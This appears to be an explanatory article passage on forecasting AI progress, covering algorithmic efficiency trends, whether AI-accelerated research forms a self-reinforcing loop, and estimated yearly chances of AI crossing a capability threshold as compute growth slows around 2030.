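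The transformer kept producing efficiency gains for years after its invention as training runs grew. If training runs stop growing, gains of this kind stop too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at very small scale may have been only about 20x over a decade. Without larger runs, researchers would also find it harder to discover improvements that show little benefit in small tests.

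However, this is a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues object more generally that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, although this shift might take time.

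### Is the research loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without more human researchers or compute. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. It is set to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is the 6.5 points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index from a 2.7-fold rise in training compute. This assumes that an equal rise in algorithmic efficiency helps as much. Each index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

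They compare this with the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

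The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate has algorithmic efficiency improving 10x a year instead of 3x. With the same growth in research effort, that lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the observed 9 percent would be enough. If research effort had instead grown 5x a year while efficiency grew 3x, the threshold would be about 22 percent.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9x acceleration at Anthropic, it raised the pace of progress there about 1.7x. Treated as a gain in research effort, that is 3 percent per point if it came gradually over the 16 points, but about 20 percent per point if it all came in the last three. Cunningham and colleagues expect the research gain per point to keep rising, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough within a few years.

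On the other hand, AI agents may quickly run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR did not see such strongly diminishing returns in Anthropic's research as a whole. This may be because people and AI work together there, or because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

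### When AI is most likely to cross a threshold

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach some threshold, such as being able to do all the work of an AI researcher. Nobody knows how much effective compute that takes. If the requirement could be almost anywhere within a wide range, the chance of crossing the threshold in a given year depends on how much of that range the growth in effective compute covers that year.

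Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. The table uses the central projection for compute and an initial algorithmic progress rate of 3x a year.

| Period | Compute growth per year | Yearly chance if algorithms slow in proportion | Yearly chance if algorithms keep improving 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | 4.5x | 11% | 11% |
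| 2029 to mid-2030 | 2.2x | 6% | 8% |
| After mid-2030 | 1.44x | 3% | 6% |

In both cases the yearly chance is highest before 2030, but the chances for the following decade are very different. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, AI has about a 31 percent chance of crossing the threshold by mid-2030 and only a 27 percent chance in the ten years after that. If algorithmic progress continues at its current pace, the chance is 35 percent by mid-2030 and 64 percent in the next ten years.

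These chances are estimated as of the end of 2026. If AI had not crossed the threshold by mid-2030, a forecaster could rule out part of the range, and the chance for the following year would be 4 or 10 percent, still lower than in 2027.

The timing also depends on the assumption that the threshold might be close. A forecaster who is confident that reaching it will take at least six more orders of magnitude of compute should see almost no chance of crossing it before 2030. For that forecaster, the slowdown makes the most likely date later.

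AI that accelerates research would change the table more than any other factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Spending would still be far below the ceiling by then, so the economic limit on compute would not matter. If the acceleration stalls because researchers can't run enough experiments, the same limit could delay the threshold by many years.

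In Epoch AI's 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman similarly said that around 2030, AI progress could either slow sharply or be reinforced by its own economic effects. Their best guesses for when AI could do all cognitive work as cheaply as people were 2034 and 2035, and one of them gave a 90 percent range of 2027 to 2050.
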